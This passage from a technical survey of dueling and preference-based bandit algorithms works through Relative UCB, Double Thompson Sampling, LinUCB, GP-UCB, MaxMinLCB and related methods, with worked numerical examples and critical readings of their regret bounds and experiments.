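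The argument is weaker when margins are small and there are few questions. If A and B meet 17 times in a session of 50 questions, A wins most of those comparisons in only about two sessions out of three. B's advantage over C is obvious after a few comparisons, and recommending B instead of A disappoints a user only slightly. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, concede that the Borda winner may be more appropriate in an extreme case, where one arm beats each of the others 50.1% of the time and another loses to it by that margin but always beats the rest.

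### Relative UCB, line by line

Relative UCB looks for the Condorcet winner by applying upper confidence bounds to pairs. If arm i has won w of its N comparisons with arm j, the upper bound on its chance of beating j is

u(i, j) = w/N + √(α ln t / N),

where t is the current round. The constant α is inside the square root here, so α = 0.51 gives a bonus about half the size of UCB1's. Zoghi and colleagues specify the following steps.

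1. Start with an empty table of wins and no favorite.
2. In each round, calculate u(i, j) and u(j, i) for every pair. Set the bound of each arm against itself to ½, and give pairs that have never met a bound well above ½.
3. List as candidates all arms whose upper bounds against every other arm are at least ½. These are the arms that could still be the Condorcet winner.
4. If there are no candidates, pick any arm at random as the champion. If the favorite is no longer a candidate, forget it. If only one candidate is left, make it both the champion and the favorite.
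5. If there are several candidates, pick the favorite as champion with probability ½ and otherwise one of the other candidates at random. Without a favorite, every candidate has the same chance.
6. As challenger, pick the arm with the highest upper bound against the champion.
7. Show the two arms, record the winner and go back to step 2.

If the session ends, the algorithm recommends the arm that leads in its direct comparisons with the largest number of others.

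Step 3 uses the bounds to judge every arm optimistically, so that bad luck doesn't exclude the true winner early. Step 6 instead uses them to judge the champion's opponents optimistically, so that the champion faces the arm with the best plausible chance of beating it. The champion can be its own challenger only when every other arm's bound against it has fallen to ½ or lower, so the algorithm keeps making informative comparisons until then.

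Suppose that after 29 comparisons A has won 8 of 12 against B and 7 of 10 against C, and B has won 4 of 7 against C. In round 30, with α = 0.51, the bounds are as follows.

| Outcome | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 of 12 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| B over A | 4 of 12 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| A over C | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| C over A | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
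| B over C | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| C over B | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Every bound is above ½, so all three arms are still candidates. Assuming there is no favorite yet, each becomes champion with probability ⅓. If the champion is A, the challenger is C, whose bound of 0.72 is just above B's 0.71. If the champion is B or C, the challenger is A. The next comparison is therefore A against C with probability ⅔ and A against B with probability ⅓. The algorithm will not compare B with C, so it already concentrates on A, the arm that looks best, even though it can't rule out any arm.

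Excluding an arm takes much longer. If an arm wins a third of its contests with A, its bound falls below ½ only when the bonus is less than ⅙, which requires N to exceed 36 × 0.51 × ln t, or about 18.4 ln t. In round 30 that would be 62 comparisons, but t increases as the system gathers them, so with three arms, the arm drops out after about 100 direct comparisons with A. If both rivals are that weak, excluding them takes more than 200 comparisons in total. If A wins only 55% of the time, as the best function on the real search engine did against the second best, each exclusion takes about 1,650 comparisons.

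It also requires many comparisons with independent results. A search engine gets these from new queries, and a system that recommends comics can show a new strip from each series every time. Asking one person a hundred times to choose between the same two strips would mostly test whether they remember their earlier answers.

### Guarantees and the choice of α

Zoghi and colleagues prove that regret grows on the order of K ln T, as in ordinary bandit problems, even though a preference matrix for K arms has about K²/2 unknown numbers. The favorite makes this possible. The Condorcet winner is eventually compared with itself, which means that no rival could plausibly beat it, and from then on it stays the favorite with high probability. Because it is then champion in at least half of the rounds, most of the learning happens in its own K − 1 pairings, which with 64 arms is 63 of 2,016. The earlier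 preprint of the same title by Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) describes a simpler algorithm without a favorite, whose bound includes a term for every pair.

In the published paper, the bound on expected regret requires α to be greater than 1, but the experiments used 0.51. A second theorem, which limits regret with high probability, holds for any α above ½. Even so, it gives no useful assurance at 0.51. Its proof relies on all the confidence bounds being correct after round

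C = ((4α − 1)K² / ((2α − 1)δ))^(1/(2α − 1)),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 16 arms and δ = 0.1, C is 7,680 for α = 1. For α = 0.51 the exponent is 50, and C is about 10²⁵⁶. Zoghi and colleagues presumably chose 0.51 because a small bonus works well in practice, and their experiments have to justify that choice without help from the theorems. With α just above 1, where the expected-regret bound does apply, excluding the weak rival from the example would take about 220 comparisons with A in place of 100.

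They also considered tighter confidence bounds, like those in KL-UCB. These could improve the leading term of the regret by at most a factor of two, because the benchmark in a duel is always a win probability of ½, where the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is highest.

### The test on search rankers

Zoghi and colleagues tested the algorithm on LETOR, a standard collection of queries and documents with human judgments of relevance. They made 64 rankers, each ordering documents by a single feature, such as PageRank. To estimate the preference matrix, they merged the results of each pair of rankers 4,000 times and simulated clicks with a model of user behavior that depends on the relevance judgments. They then drew the outcomes of all comparisons from that matrix, so no person answered questions during the test.

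The experiment used random subsets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers, with 100 runs for each algorithm and up to 4.5 million rounds per run. According to the preprint, Relative UCB had 5 to 10 times less regret than Condorcet SAVAGE in the long run. It also identified the best ranker more accurately, in roughly a fifth of the time. The published version claims only that Relative UCB had less than half of SAVAGE's regret by the end of each experiment, and that its worst run had considerably less regret than SAVAGE's best. The two versions tested slightly different algorithms, one without a favorite and one with, so the figures don't necessarily conflict, but the published figure is the better one to cite.

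Beat the Mean did worst, and its regret was still growing linearly after 4.5 million rounds. The preprint suggests this was because the three sets of rankers needed γ values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3, and 47.3⁷ is more than 500 billion. Real comparisons violated the earlier methods' assumptions badly enough to make their guarantees meaningless. SAVAGE and Relative UCB required only a Condorcet winner, which existed in at least 97% of the subsets of any given size drawn from the 64 rankers, whereas a consistent order of all arms became rare as subsets grew.

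The result is convincing for a search engine, which can spread millions of comparisons across its users. At five seconds each, 4.5 million comparisons would take one person 6,250 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The shortest horizon the experiment used for SAVAGE and Beat the Mean was 1,000 rounds, already a long session for one person. Relative UCB's lead over SAVAGE therefore doesn't show how it would compare after 20 or 50 questions, when it would hardly have excluded any arms.

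### Building dueling algorithms from ordinary ones

Relative UCB needed a new design and proof, whereas Ailon and colleagues looked for ways to reuse ordinary bandit algorithms, including those for very many related arms. They assume that each arm has a hidden value between 0 and 1, and that an arm with value a is preferred to one with value b with probability (1 + a − b)/2. Under this assumption, as under the Bradley-Terry model, the Condorcet and Borda winners cannot conflict, so UCB with random opponents would find the best arm. However, it would also keep showing poor opponents forever, so each of their three methods replaces the random opponent with one that improves over time.

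Doubler divides the session into stages of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. In each round, an ordinary bandit algorithm such as UCB picks the right arm and receives a reward of 1 when that arm wins. Doubler draws the left arm at random from the arms that appeared on the right during the previous stage. The left arm's distribution is therefore fixed within a stage, so each right arm has a fixed chance of winning and UCB's usual guarantee applies. The left side improves one stage after the right side does. Because UCB restarts at every stage, the regret bound grows as (ln T)², but the method also works with infinitely many arms.

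MultiSBM gives each arm its own copy of UCB. If A is on the left, A's copy picks the opponent and is updated with the result, and that opponent becomes the left arm in the next round. Each copy always faces the same left arm, so it too has an ordinary bandit problem. Ailon and colleagues prove that for large T the total regret of the K copies is comparable to that of a single UCB, rather than K times as large. This is because the best arm soon appears on the left most of the time, so its copy gets most of the updates.

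Sparring is the simplest of these methods. One copy of UCB picks the left arm and another picks the right. After each comparison, the copy that picked the winner receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. The proof for UCB doesn't apply, because each copy's chance of winning changes as the other learns. Ailon and colleagues suggest that the copies could get stuck on poor arms, but expect Sparring's regret to be about as low as that of the copies it uses.

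They tested all three methods against Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean with six arms, for up to 32,000 rounds and 400 runs per setting. They combined five sets of hidden values with three formulas for turning values into choices, and also used the matrix from the real search engine. Sparring had the lowest regret in every setting, including those that the theory doesn't cover. It is attractive as a baseline mainly because anyone with UCB code can build it in a few lines. They did not test Relative UCB, which appeared in the same year.

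MultiSBM can perform poorly when the assumption of hidden values fails. Suppose that, among four arms, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each in 95% of comparisons, while A beats all three in 55%. A is the Condorcet winner. In MultiSBM, B's copy of UCB learns to pick D, the arm most likely to beat B. Likewise, D's copy learns to pick C, and C's copy learns to pick B, so the algorithm keeps cycling through these three arms and seldom shows A. Relative UCB avoids this because B, C and D each lose heavily to some arm and soon drop off the list of candidates, which leaves A.

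### When no arm beats all the others

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of users rank three arms in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Each user is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Pooling different people's answers can thus create a cycle that no single person has.

With enough data from these users, Relative UCB excludes every arm. It then keeps picking a champion at random and comparing it with the arm that beats it, without end. Its regret is undefined because there is no winner to measure it against.

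Researchers therefore turned to the Copeland winner, the arm that beats the most other arms. At least one always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Copeland winner. The regret of a round is the highest share of rivals that any arm beats minus the average share beaten by the two arms shown. Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB), published in 2015, extends Relative UCB to find a Copeland winner. The Copeland criterion ignores margins, so beating an arm 51% of the time counts as much as beating it 99% of the time. Arms can also tie for Copeland winner, as the three above do. A Borda winner also always exists and takes margins into account, so plain UCB with random opponents can be useful when cycles are likely.

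### Double Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling can get stuck in duels. A good algorithm should eventually compare the best arm with itself, but such rounds add no data, so an algorithm that starts pairing a poor arm with itself too early could keep doing so. Wu and Liu solved this problem by drawing separate samples to choose each of the two arms.

Double Thompson Sampling starts with a uniform prior over each pair's win probability and updates it as ordinary Thompson sampling does for yes-or-no rewards. In each round, it first uses upper bounds like those of Relative UCB to exclude arms that are unlikely to be Copeland winners. It then samples a win probability for every pair and picks the remaining arm that beats the most others in that sample. To choose the second arm, it samples each arm's probability of beating the first again, fixing the first arm's probability against itself at ½,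 and picks the arm with the highest value. It excludes any arm already known to beat the first, because another comparison would add little information.

After the 29 comparisons in the earlier example, the upper bounds exclude no arm, and the draws favor A over B with a probability of 87%, A over C with 89% and B over C with 64%. Double Thompson Sampling then picks A as the first arm in about 80% of rounds, compared with a third under Relative UCB. When A comes first, there is a 77% chance that neither rival's draw exceeds ½, in which case A is paired with itself. Double Thompson Sampling would therefore show A alone in about 62% of rounds at this stage, whereas Relative UCB never would.

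If A is the best arm, this greatly reduces regret. Wu and Liu measured the reduction on preference matrices from a Microsoft collection of search data, with five rankers, 500 runs per test and α = 0.51 for all algorithms that use these upper bounds. On a matrix with a Condorcet winner, Double Thompson Sampling did much better than Relative UCB and the other existing algorithms. It even had lower regret than RMED1, whose long-run regret is provably the lowest possible, because Double Thompson Sampling reached its long-run rate sooner.

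The second matrix had no Condorcet winner, and three of its five rankers tied as Copeland winners. D-TS+, a variant that breaks ties by estimated regret, had less than a tenth of CCB's regret. The original version had higher regret than ECW-RMED, another algorithm for Copeland winners, because it kept exploring all three tied rankers. However, ECW-RMED was erratic. The standard deviation of its regret across runs was almost twice the average, compared with about 13% of the average for D-TS+.

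Double Thompson Sampling still contains a UCB algorithm, and its proof depends on the upper and lower bounds. Without them, it could stay for a long time with an arm that easily beats most rivals but narrowly loses to the Condorcet winner. Wu and Liu report that in most practical settings the upper bounds seldom exclude any arm, so the random draws must account for most of the improvement. So by 2016, a new method that beat only Relative UCB had not beaten the strongest available baseline for regret.

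The algorithms could rank differently in a short interview. If an interviewer has 50 questions and will be judged only on the final recommendation, comparing A with itself gains nothing, but Double Thompson Sampling would do this for most of the questions left after 29 comparisons. Relative UCB would use those questions to compare A with its rivals. An experimenter who wants to use Double Thompson Sampling as a baseline for short interviews should at least compare A with its closest rival whenever the algorithm would compare A with itself.

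## From 2010: upper confidence bounds that use features of items and people

The algorithms described so far learn about each item separately, so they need answers about every strip before they can rank them all. Treating a series as one arm reduces the number of arms but ignores differences between the strips in it.

Methods that use features describe each item with a list of numbers, such as how much office humor and politics a comic strip contains, and learn how the reader's taste depends on them. One answer then changes the estimates for many items, including some that the reader has never seen. But the designer has to assume something about the form of this dependence, and if the assumption is wrong, the estimates can stay wrong however many questions the reader answers.

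### LinUCB

Lihong Li and three co-authors introduced LinUCB in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). It assumes that an item's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features x, and it estimates the weights θ from the rewards r received so far:

A = I + Σ x xᵀ, b = Σ r x, θ̂ = A⁻¹ b.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the sums run over the items already shown. This is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero when there is little data. LinUCB then picks the item with the highest index, where

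index = xᵀθ̂ + α √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The square root is the width, which is small if the system has already shown many items with similar features. If each arm has a feature of its own, the width after s ratings is 1/√(s + 1), so LinUCB becomes much like UCB1 without the logarithm.

The published algorithm keeps a separate A and b for each news article, so it learns which kinds of visitors click on each one. To learn one person's taste, a designer can use a single A and b for all items and let the features describe the items. Suppose the first feature measures office humor and the second politics. A reader rated three office strips with features (1, 0) at 0.8 on average, and one political strip with features (0, 1) at 0.4. Then A has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, b = (2.4, 0.4), and the weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The weights are lower than the reader's ratings because the identity matrix has the same effect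 as one extra rating of 0 for each feature.

| Strip | Features | Estimate | Width | Index, α = 1 | Index, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Political | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Office politics | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 0.84 |

With α = 1, LinUCB shows the strip about office politics, a kind the reader has never rated. If the reader rates it 0.9, the weights become 0.64 and 0.31. The estimate for political strips rises by half and its width falls from 0.71 to 0.62, even though the reader has not seen another political strip.

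Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on a log of over 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, where the site had picked articles at random. They replayed the log one event at a time. When LinUCB picked the article that the visitor had actually seen, they counted any click and updated the algorithm. Otherwise, they skipped the event. LinUCB received 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm without features, and its advantage was larger when data was scarcer. The gain is relative, so a click rate of 4% would become 4.5%. Because the result pools a great many visitors, it is good evidence for using features but weak evidence about learning one person's taste in 20 questions.

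### GP-UCB for smooth preferences

A weighted sum can't describe a reader who likes strips with a little politics but dislikes those with none or a lot. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues analyzed GP-UCB, which can learn such preferences, in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). GP-UCB needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. It models the items' values as a Gaussian process, which means they are jointly normal, with correlations given by the kernel. After some ratings, it computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every item and picks the item with the highest μ(x) + √β σ(x).

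Suppose that before any ratings, each strip's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that rating noise has a variance of 0.25. A reader rates one strip +1. The table shows the result for that strip, a strip that has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and an unrelated strip.

| Strip | Mean | Standard deviation | Index, √β = 1 | Index, √β = 2 | Index, √β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
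| Already rated | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 2.14 |
| Similar | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.34 | 2.04 | 2.74 |
| Unrelated | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

GP-UCB next picks the similar strip if √β is 1 or 2, and the unrelated strip if √β is 3. This exploration constant therefore determines how far from known favorites the algorithm explores.

Srinivas and colleagues bound regret in terms of the maximal information gain γ, the most that T observations could reveal about the unknown function. If most items are similar under the kernel, a few ratings reveal most of what there is to know, and γ grows slowly with T. According to de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012), in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, this bound means that regret falls at a rate of about 1/√t after t noisy observations, so halving it takes about four times as many. They prove a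 much faster, exponential rate for observations without noise, but people's ratings are noisy.

UCB's performance depends heavily on the model used to compute its bounds, and unsuitable features can be worse than none. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) compares versions of UCB that share a selection rule but use different models. Each version was used to find the peak of the Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local peaks, from yes-or-no answers about single points. The version that treated all points as unrelated learned more slowly than two versions with kernels. The version with a linear model did worst in the long run, since its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

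### Saha's rule: the most uncertain pair

The same approach works for comparisons if the model describes pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features, the chance of preferring x to y depends only on θᵀ(x − y), so each answer is an observation about the difference x − y. The width of a pair is

w(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − y)), with V = λI + Σ (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the pairs already shown and λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty.

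*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) uses this width in a rule named Maximum-Informative-Pair, which later authors credit to Aadirupa Saha (2021) and call MaxInP or InfoMax. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, set out its steps:

1. Estimate θ by maximum likelihood from the answers so far.
2. Keep as candidates all items x for which θ̂ᵀ(x − y) + β w(x, y) is at least 0 against every other item y. These are the items that could still be the best.
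3. Show the two candidates with the largest width.

With the three strips above and λ = 1, the starting widths are 1.41 for office against political, 0.89 for office against office politics, and 0.63 for political against office politics. The rule shows the office and political strips first because that pair has the largest width. One answer lowers the three widths to 0.82, 0.57 and 0.43, so it also reduces the uncertainty about the office politics strip, which the reader hasn't seen.

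If the confidence bounds are correct, no candidate is worse than the best item by more than 2β times the largest width, so reducing that width also limits regret. But the rule ignores the candidates' estimated values, so early in a session, when almost every item is a candidate, it can show two poor ones. Deb and colleagues propose a safer version for systems that already have a trusted recommendation policy. It keeps a running total of the estimated value of the better item in each pair. If the next pair could bring this total too far below the trusted policy's, the system shows the policy's item with whichever candidate makes the comparison most informative. In simulations, this version always stayed within the limit with a moderate increase in regret, while Saha's original rule broke the limit early in nearly all settings.

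### Optimistic preferential Bayesian optimization

Preferential Bayesian optimization looks for the best point of an unknown function by comparing points two at a time. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced POP-BO when most such methods had no guarantee on regret. In each round, POP-BO compares the new point from the previous round with the point that could plausibly beat it by the most.

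POP-BO treats a function as plausible if its log-likelihood is within a set tolerance of the best-fitting function's. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a known kernel, and uses a number B to limit both the function's complexity and the size of its values. Each new item is compared with the previous one, so a reader who remembers the last comic needs to look at only 21 comics to make 20 comparisons. Xu and colleagues had room temperature in mind, where each new setting takes time to try.

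The experiments compared POP-BO with three earlier methods on seven standard test functions, using 30 runs of 30 simulated comparisons each, which is close to the length of a session with a person. POP-BO's final recommendation was the best on average for six of the seven functions. It fell short of the optimum by 0.31 on the Branin function, against 0.71 for the next best method, and by 0.35 on Levy13, against 1.06. Its lead on Eggholder was negligible, at 1.83 against 1.87 with standard deviations of almost 1. On functions drawn from a Gaussian process, one of the earlier methods, qEUBO, made slightly better final recommendations than standard POP-BO but had over 2.5 times as much regret. POP-BO did better than qEUBO there too when it recommended the peak of the best-fitting function. The experiments didn't include random choice or an older UCB method, so the results don't show how much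 of POP-BO's success came from optimism.

### MaxMinLCB

Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm, MaxMinLCB, chooses both items together by treating the choice as a game between a leader and a follower. For each possible first item, it finds the opponent against which that item's lower confidence bound is lowest. It then picks the item for which this lowest bound is highest, along with that opponent. Like Saha's rule, it considers only items that could still be the best.

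Suppose, for example, that the estimated chances are 0.60 for A over B, 0.71 for A over C and 0.62 for B over C, with margins of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.35. The lower bounds are then 0.45, 0.41 and 0.27.

| First item | against A | against B | against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

MaxMinLCB compares A with C. Saha's rule would compare B with C, the pair with the widest margin, and leave out A, the item that looks best. A low lower bound for A against C is the same as a high upper bound for C against A, so Relative UCB would also pick C to challenge A. The two algorithms differ in how they pick the first item, which Relative UCB draws at random from the candidates.

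MaxMinLCB assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a kernel that suits the reader's preferences. Pásztor and colleagues tested it against five other selection rules over 2,000 simulated comparisons, with 20 runs on each of eight problems. They gave all six rules the same model and confidence bounds, so the rules differed only in how they chose pairs. Seven problems were standard test functions. The eighth used 20 people's Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants, with 32 features per restaurant and estimates for missing ratings. The table gives average regret, with standard errors, for three of the problems.

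| Problem | MaxMinLCB | MultiSBM | Relative UCB | Saha's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 104 ± 13 | 89 ± 13 | 101 ± 14 | 340 ± 2 |
| Ackley | 56 ± 2 | 65 ± 0.5 | 84 ± 0.7 | 120 ± 1 |
| Yelp | 175 ± 22 | 199 ± 25 | 214 ± 22 | 409 ± 15 |

MaxMinLCB had the lowest average regret in four of the eight problems, and MultiSBM, which Ailon and colleagues had published ten years earlier, beat it in the other four. Pásztor and colleagues nonetheless conclude that MaxMinLCB consistently outperforms the other rules. On Yelp, the gap between the two is smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. MaxMinLCB's clearest wins were on functions with many local peaks. With these confidence bounds, MultiSBM selects pairs the same way as POP-BO. An old UCB rule can therefore be a strong baseline if it uses the new method's model.

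Saha's rule had the highest or joint-highest regret in seven of the eight problems. The test did not measure simple regret, on which a rule designed to gather information might do better.

### Neural dueling bandits

With a kernel, someone has to specify in advance what makes two items similar. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, let a neural network learn this from the answers. Their algorithm picks the item with the highest value h(x), as estimated by the network, and pairs it with the item that has the highest h(x) + ν w(x, first item), where ν is the exploration constant. The width w uses the same formula as before, but the features are now the network's gradients, which describe how its output would change if each of its weights changed slightly. Another version replaces the bonus with a random draw, as in Thompson sampling.

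In simulations with five items per round and five features per item, both versions had lower regret than three methods with linear models. Verma and colleagues present the results only as plots, in which the linear methods' regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The hidden values were 10(xᵀθ)² in one test and cos(3xᵀθ) in the other. Both functions give x and −x the same value, and the features were equally likely to be positive or negative, so a linear model could learn almost nothing. The experiment shows that the network can learn functions that a linear model can't. Testing the selection rule would require comparing it with other rules that use the same network.

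### Saturation

The width of a pair shares a weakness with all these linear formulas, because it depends on which pairs the system has shown but not on how predictable the answers were. If a reader loves one strip and hates another, the answer is easy to predict, but the width shrinks as much as it would after a close comparison. Saha's rule is especially prone to this problem because it looks for very different items.

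Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. The logistic curve is almost flat when the difference between two values is large, so answers give little information about the exact size of the difference. The reader picks the worse item about once in 149 comparisons if the true difference is 5 and about once in 1,098 if it is 7, so telling these two cases apart would take hundreds of questions.

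| Difference in value | Chance of preferring the better item | Slope of the curve | 1 / slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,028 |

The number of answers needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the last column, so a difference near 5 takes about 38 times as many answers as a difference near 0. Theorists write κ for 1 / slope at the largest possible difference. Some papers, including Deb and colleagues', use κ for the slope itself, so their formulas have 1/κ where others have κ.

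*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) compares how earlier regret bounds depend on κ. Ignoring logarithms, Saha's bound for d features grows as κd√T. The bound for neural dueling bandits has the same form, with a measure of the network's complexity in place of d. MaxMinLCB's bound grows as κ²γ√T. The paper gives POP-BO's bound as (γT)^(3/4), which grows faster with T. A more complicated method from 2025 removed κ from the kernel bound, but whether κ could be removed for more general models was still open.

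Two papers of September 2026 answer it. GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, shows the pair with the highest sum of both estimated values plus the uncertainty about their difference. The part of its regret bound that grows as √T doesn't contain κ, which appears only in a separate term of lower order. SI-CDB, by Zhang and colleagues, shows the item with the highest estimate and then picks an opponent b that maximizes

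estimated value of b + 2 × (estimated lead of the first item over b − the smallest plausible lead).

Its bound also confines the exponential factor to a term that grows only with the logarithm of T.

These improvements are possible because a good algorithm soon stops showing poor items and compares only items of nearly equal value, where the curve is steepest and answers are most informative. The curve's smallest slope matters only for the early comparisons. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. Xu and colleagues had thought it reasonable that regret would be higher with comparisons, by a factor of about T^(1/4), because comparisons contain less information. The newer bounds suggest that this factor came from the method of proof.

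The conclusion applies to long runs, and an interview consists almost entirely of early comparisons. Like UCB1's bound, GINOP's is of little use for 50 questions. If values range from −5 to 5, regret over those 50 questions cannot exceed 500, but the bound's lower-order term is κ, about 22,000, multiplied by another quantity. In practice, short sessions should avoid questions with obvious answers. A UCB baseline can account for this by multiplying each pair's contribution to V by the estimated slope of the curve for that pair, so that obvious answers hardly reduce the width.

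### Proven widths and approximate ones

For linear and kernel models, theorists can prove that the true values lie within the confidence bounds for all items and all rounds at once, with a probability the designer chooses. The proof is possible because the width has an exact formula and the best-fitting model satisfies a simple equation, so the only source of error is the noise in the answers. The price is a very large multiplier. For Saha's rule with linear values, Deb and colleagues prove that the bounds hold with

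β = κ × [½ √(d ln(1 + 4L²(t − 1)/(λd)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + S√λ],

where δ is the permitted chance of failure, L the greatest length of a feature vector and S that of the weight vector.

With two features, L = 1, S = 1.5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, values differ by at most 3 and κ is 22. After 20 comparisons, β is 74. If all 20 were between an office strip and a political one, the width for that pair is 0.22 and the bonus is 16, more than five times the largest possible difference. The bonus would fall to 3 after about 775 comparisons of these two kinds of strip. Until then, the rule excludes neither kind, whatever the reader answers.

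POP-BO's proven tolerance is no more useful in a short session. After 30 comparisons, the log-likelihoods of any two functions that the model allows differ by at most 60B. With δ = 0.05, the theorem's tolerance is at least 99B, so the algorithm would not exclude any function. The same calculation shows that it could not exclude any in the first 100 comparisons. Xu and colleagues set the tolerance to 1 in an illustration with up to 15 comparisons. Their good results after 30 comparisons presumably also depended on a much smaller value than the theorem requires.

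Neural networks add a second problem. Verma and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that an extremely wide network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are its gradients at the start of training. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to

m^(−1/6) × √(ln m) × L³ × (t/λ)^(4/3),

where m is the number of units in each layer and L is now the number of layers. For the network in their experiments, with L = 3 and λ = 1, this expression falls below 1 after 20 answers only if each layer has more than 10²⁴ units. The network had 50. They also set ν to 1.0 instead of the value in the theorem, and recalculated the gradients as the network learned, which the proof does not cover. None of this makes the algorithm a bad one, but its evidence is experimental.

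Even the formula for the width becomes impractical in a large network, because a network with a billion weights would need a matrix V with 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers therefore often train an ensemble, several networks that start from different random weights, and use the spread of their predictions as the width. This takes far less computation and often gives sensible widths, since the predictions tend to differ more on items unlike any in the data. But networks with the same design and training data can also make the same wrong prediction, and no theorem like those for linear models limits how often this happens.

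A UCB baseline that uses an ensemble therefore works only as well as the ensemble's spread measures uncertainty. If the spread is too small, the baseline becomes nearly greedy, and if it is too large, the baseline explores for too long. Halving the spread has the same effect as halving the exploration constant, so a constant that suits one ensemble may be wrong for another. If such a baseline loses to a new method, the cause may be poor uncertainty estimates rather than the selection rule. Experimenters can check this by testing whether predictions on held-out comparisons are less accurate where the spread is larger. They can also give every method the same ensemble, as Pásztor and colleagues gave every method the same confidence bounds, and retune the constant for each method.

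## From 2017: questions chosen for what they teach

If it doesn't matter which items people see during the interview, UCB's tendency to avoid showing poor items is a drawback with no benefit. The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues quantifies this drawback by giving a lower bound on the simple regret of any algorithm with low cumulative regret, and its proof shows how mistaken recommendations arise.

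### How low regret leads to wrong recommendations

Suppose a reader happens to have disliked every strip so far from both the best and the worst of three series. The algorithm can mistakenly recommend the middle series, or it can pick one of the other two, but the reader's answers give it no good way to tell which of those is the best. A rule that happens to pick the best series would pick the worst if the two swapped places, which is why the theorem guarantees high simple regret for at least one ordering of the arms, but not necessarily for all of them.

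The probability of such a run of bad luck depends on how often the algorithm returns to a series that has done badly so far. If the reader likes 60% of strips from the best series, the chance of disliking s strips in a row is 0.4 to the power s. A low-regret algorithm gives an unpromising series a number of trials proportional to ln n. If that number is 2 ln n, for example, the series gets about 9 trials in 100 rounds and 14 in 1,000, and the chance of seeing only dislikes falls from about 1 in 4,600 to 1 in 310,000. Equal sampling gives the series a third of all rounds, so the chance of seeing only dislikes is already below 1 in 10¹³ after 100 rounds and about 1 in 10¹³² after 1,000.

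A larger bonus makes UCB return more often. Bubeck and colleagues write the bonus as √(α ln t / s), so UCB1 has α = 2 in their notation. If the algorithm finally recommends the arm it has shown most, its expected simple regret with K arms is at most

K/(α − 1) × (n/K − 1)^(−2(α − 1)).

This bound falls roughly as 1/n² for α = 2 and as 1/n⁴ for α = 3, while the bound on regret grows in proportion to α. An experimenter who has tuned UCB for low regret has therefore probably made the bonus too small for finding the best arm in a long run. However, for three arms with a gap of 0.2 and α = 2, the first bound applies only after about 5,130 rounds.

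The simulations in which UCB did better than equal sampling were much shorter. Bubeck and colleagues simulated two problems, each with 20 yes-or-no arms, 10,000 times each. In one of them, equal sampling could compete with UCB for up to about 80 rounds, or four trials per arm. After that UCB was ahead because it concentrated on the few arms that might be best, and equal sampling didn't overtake it within the range they plotted. They also found that recommending the arm with the highest average works better in practice than recommending the most-shown arm, although the theory favors the most-shown arm for UCB. A paper that uses UCB as a baseline for simple regret should therefore report how UCB made its final recommendation.

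Successive Rejects, an algorithm made for simple regret, divides the budget into K − 1 phases and drops the arm with the lowest average at the end of each. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* gives its simple regret as being of order

exp(−c n / (H ln K)),

where c is a constant and H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the worse arms. A rival that is worse by 0.1 adds 100 to H and one that is worse by 0.4 adds about 6, so the close rival determines how many questions the task needs. UCB divides its exploration among the rivals in similar proportions. In a long session, though, it spends nearly all its rounds on the leader, and the close rival gets too few.

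### LUCB: the leader and its strongest challenger

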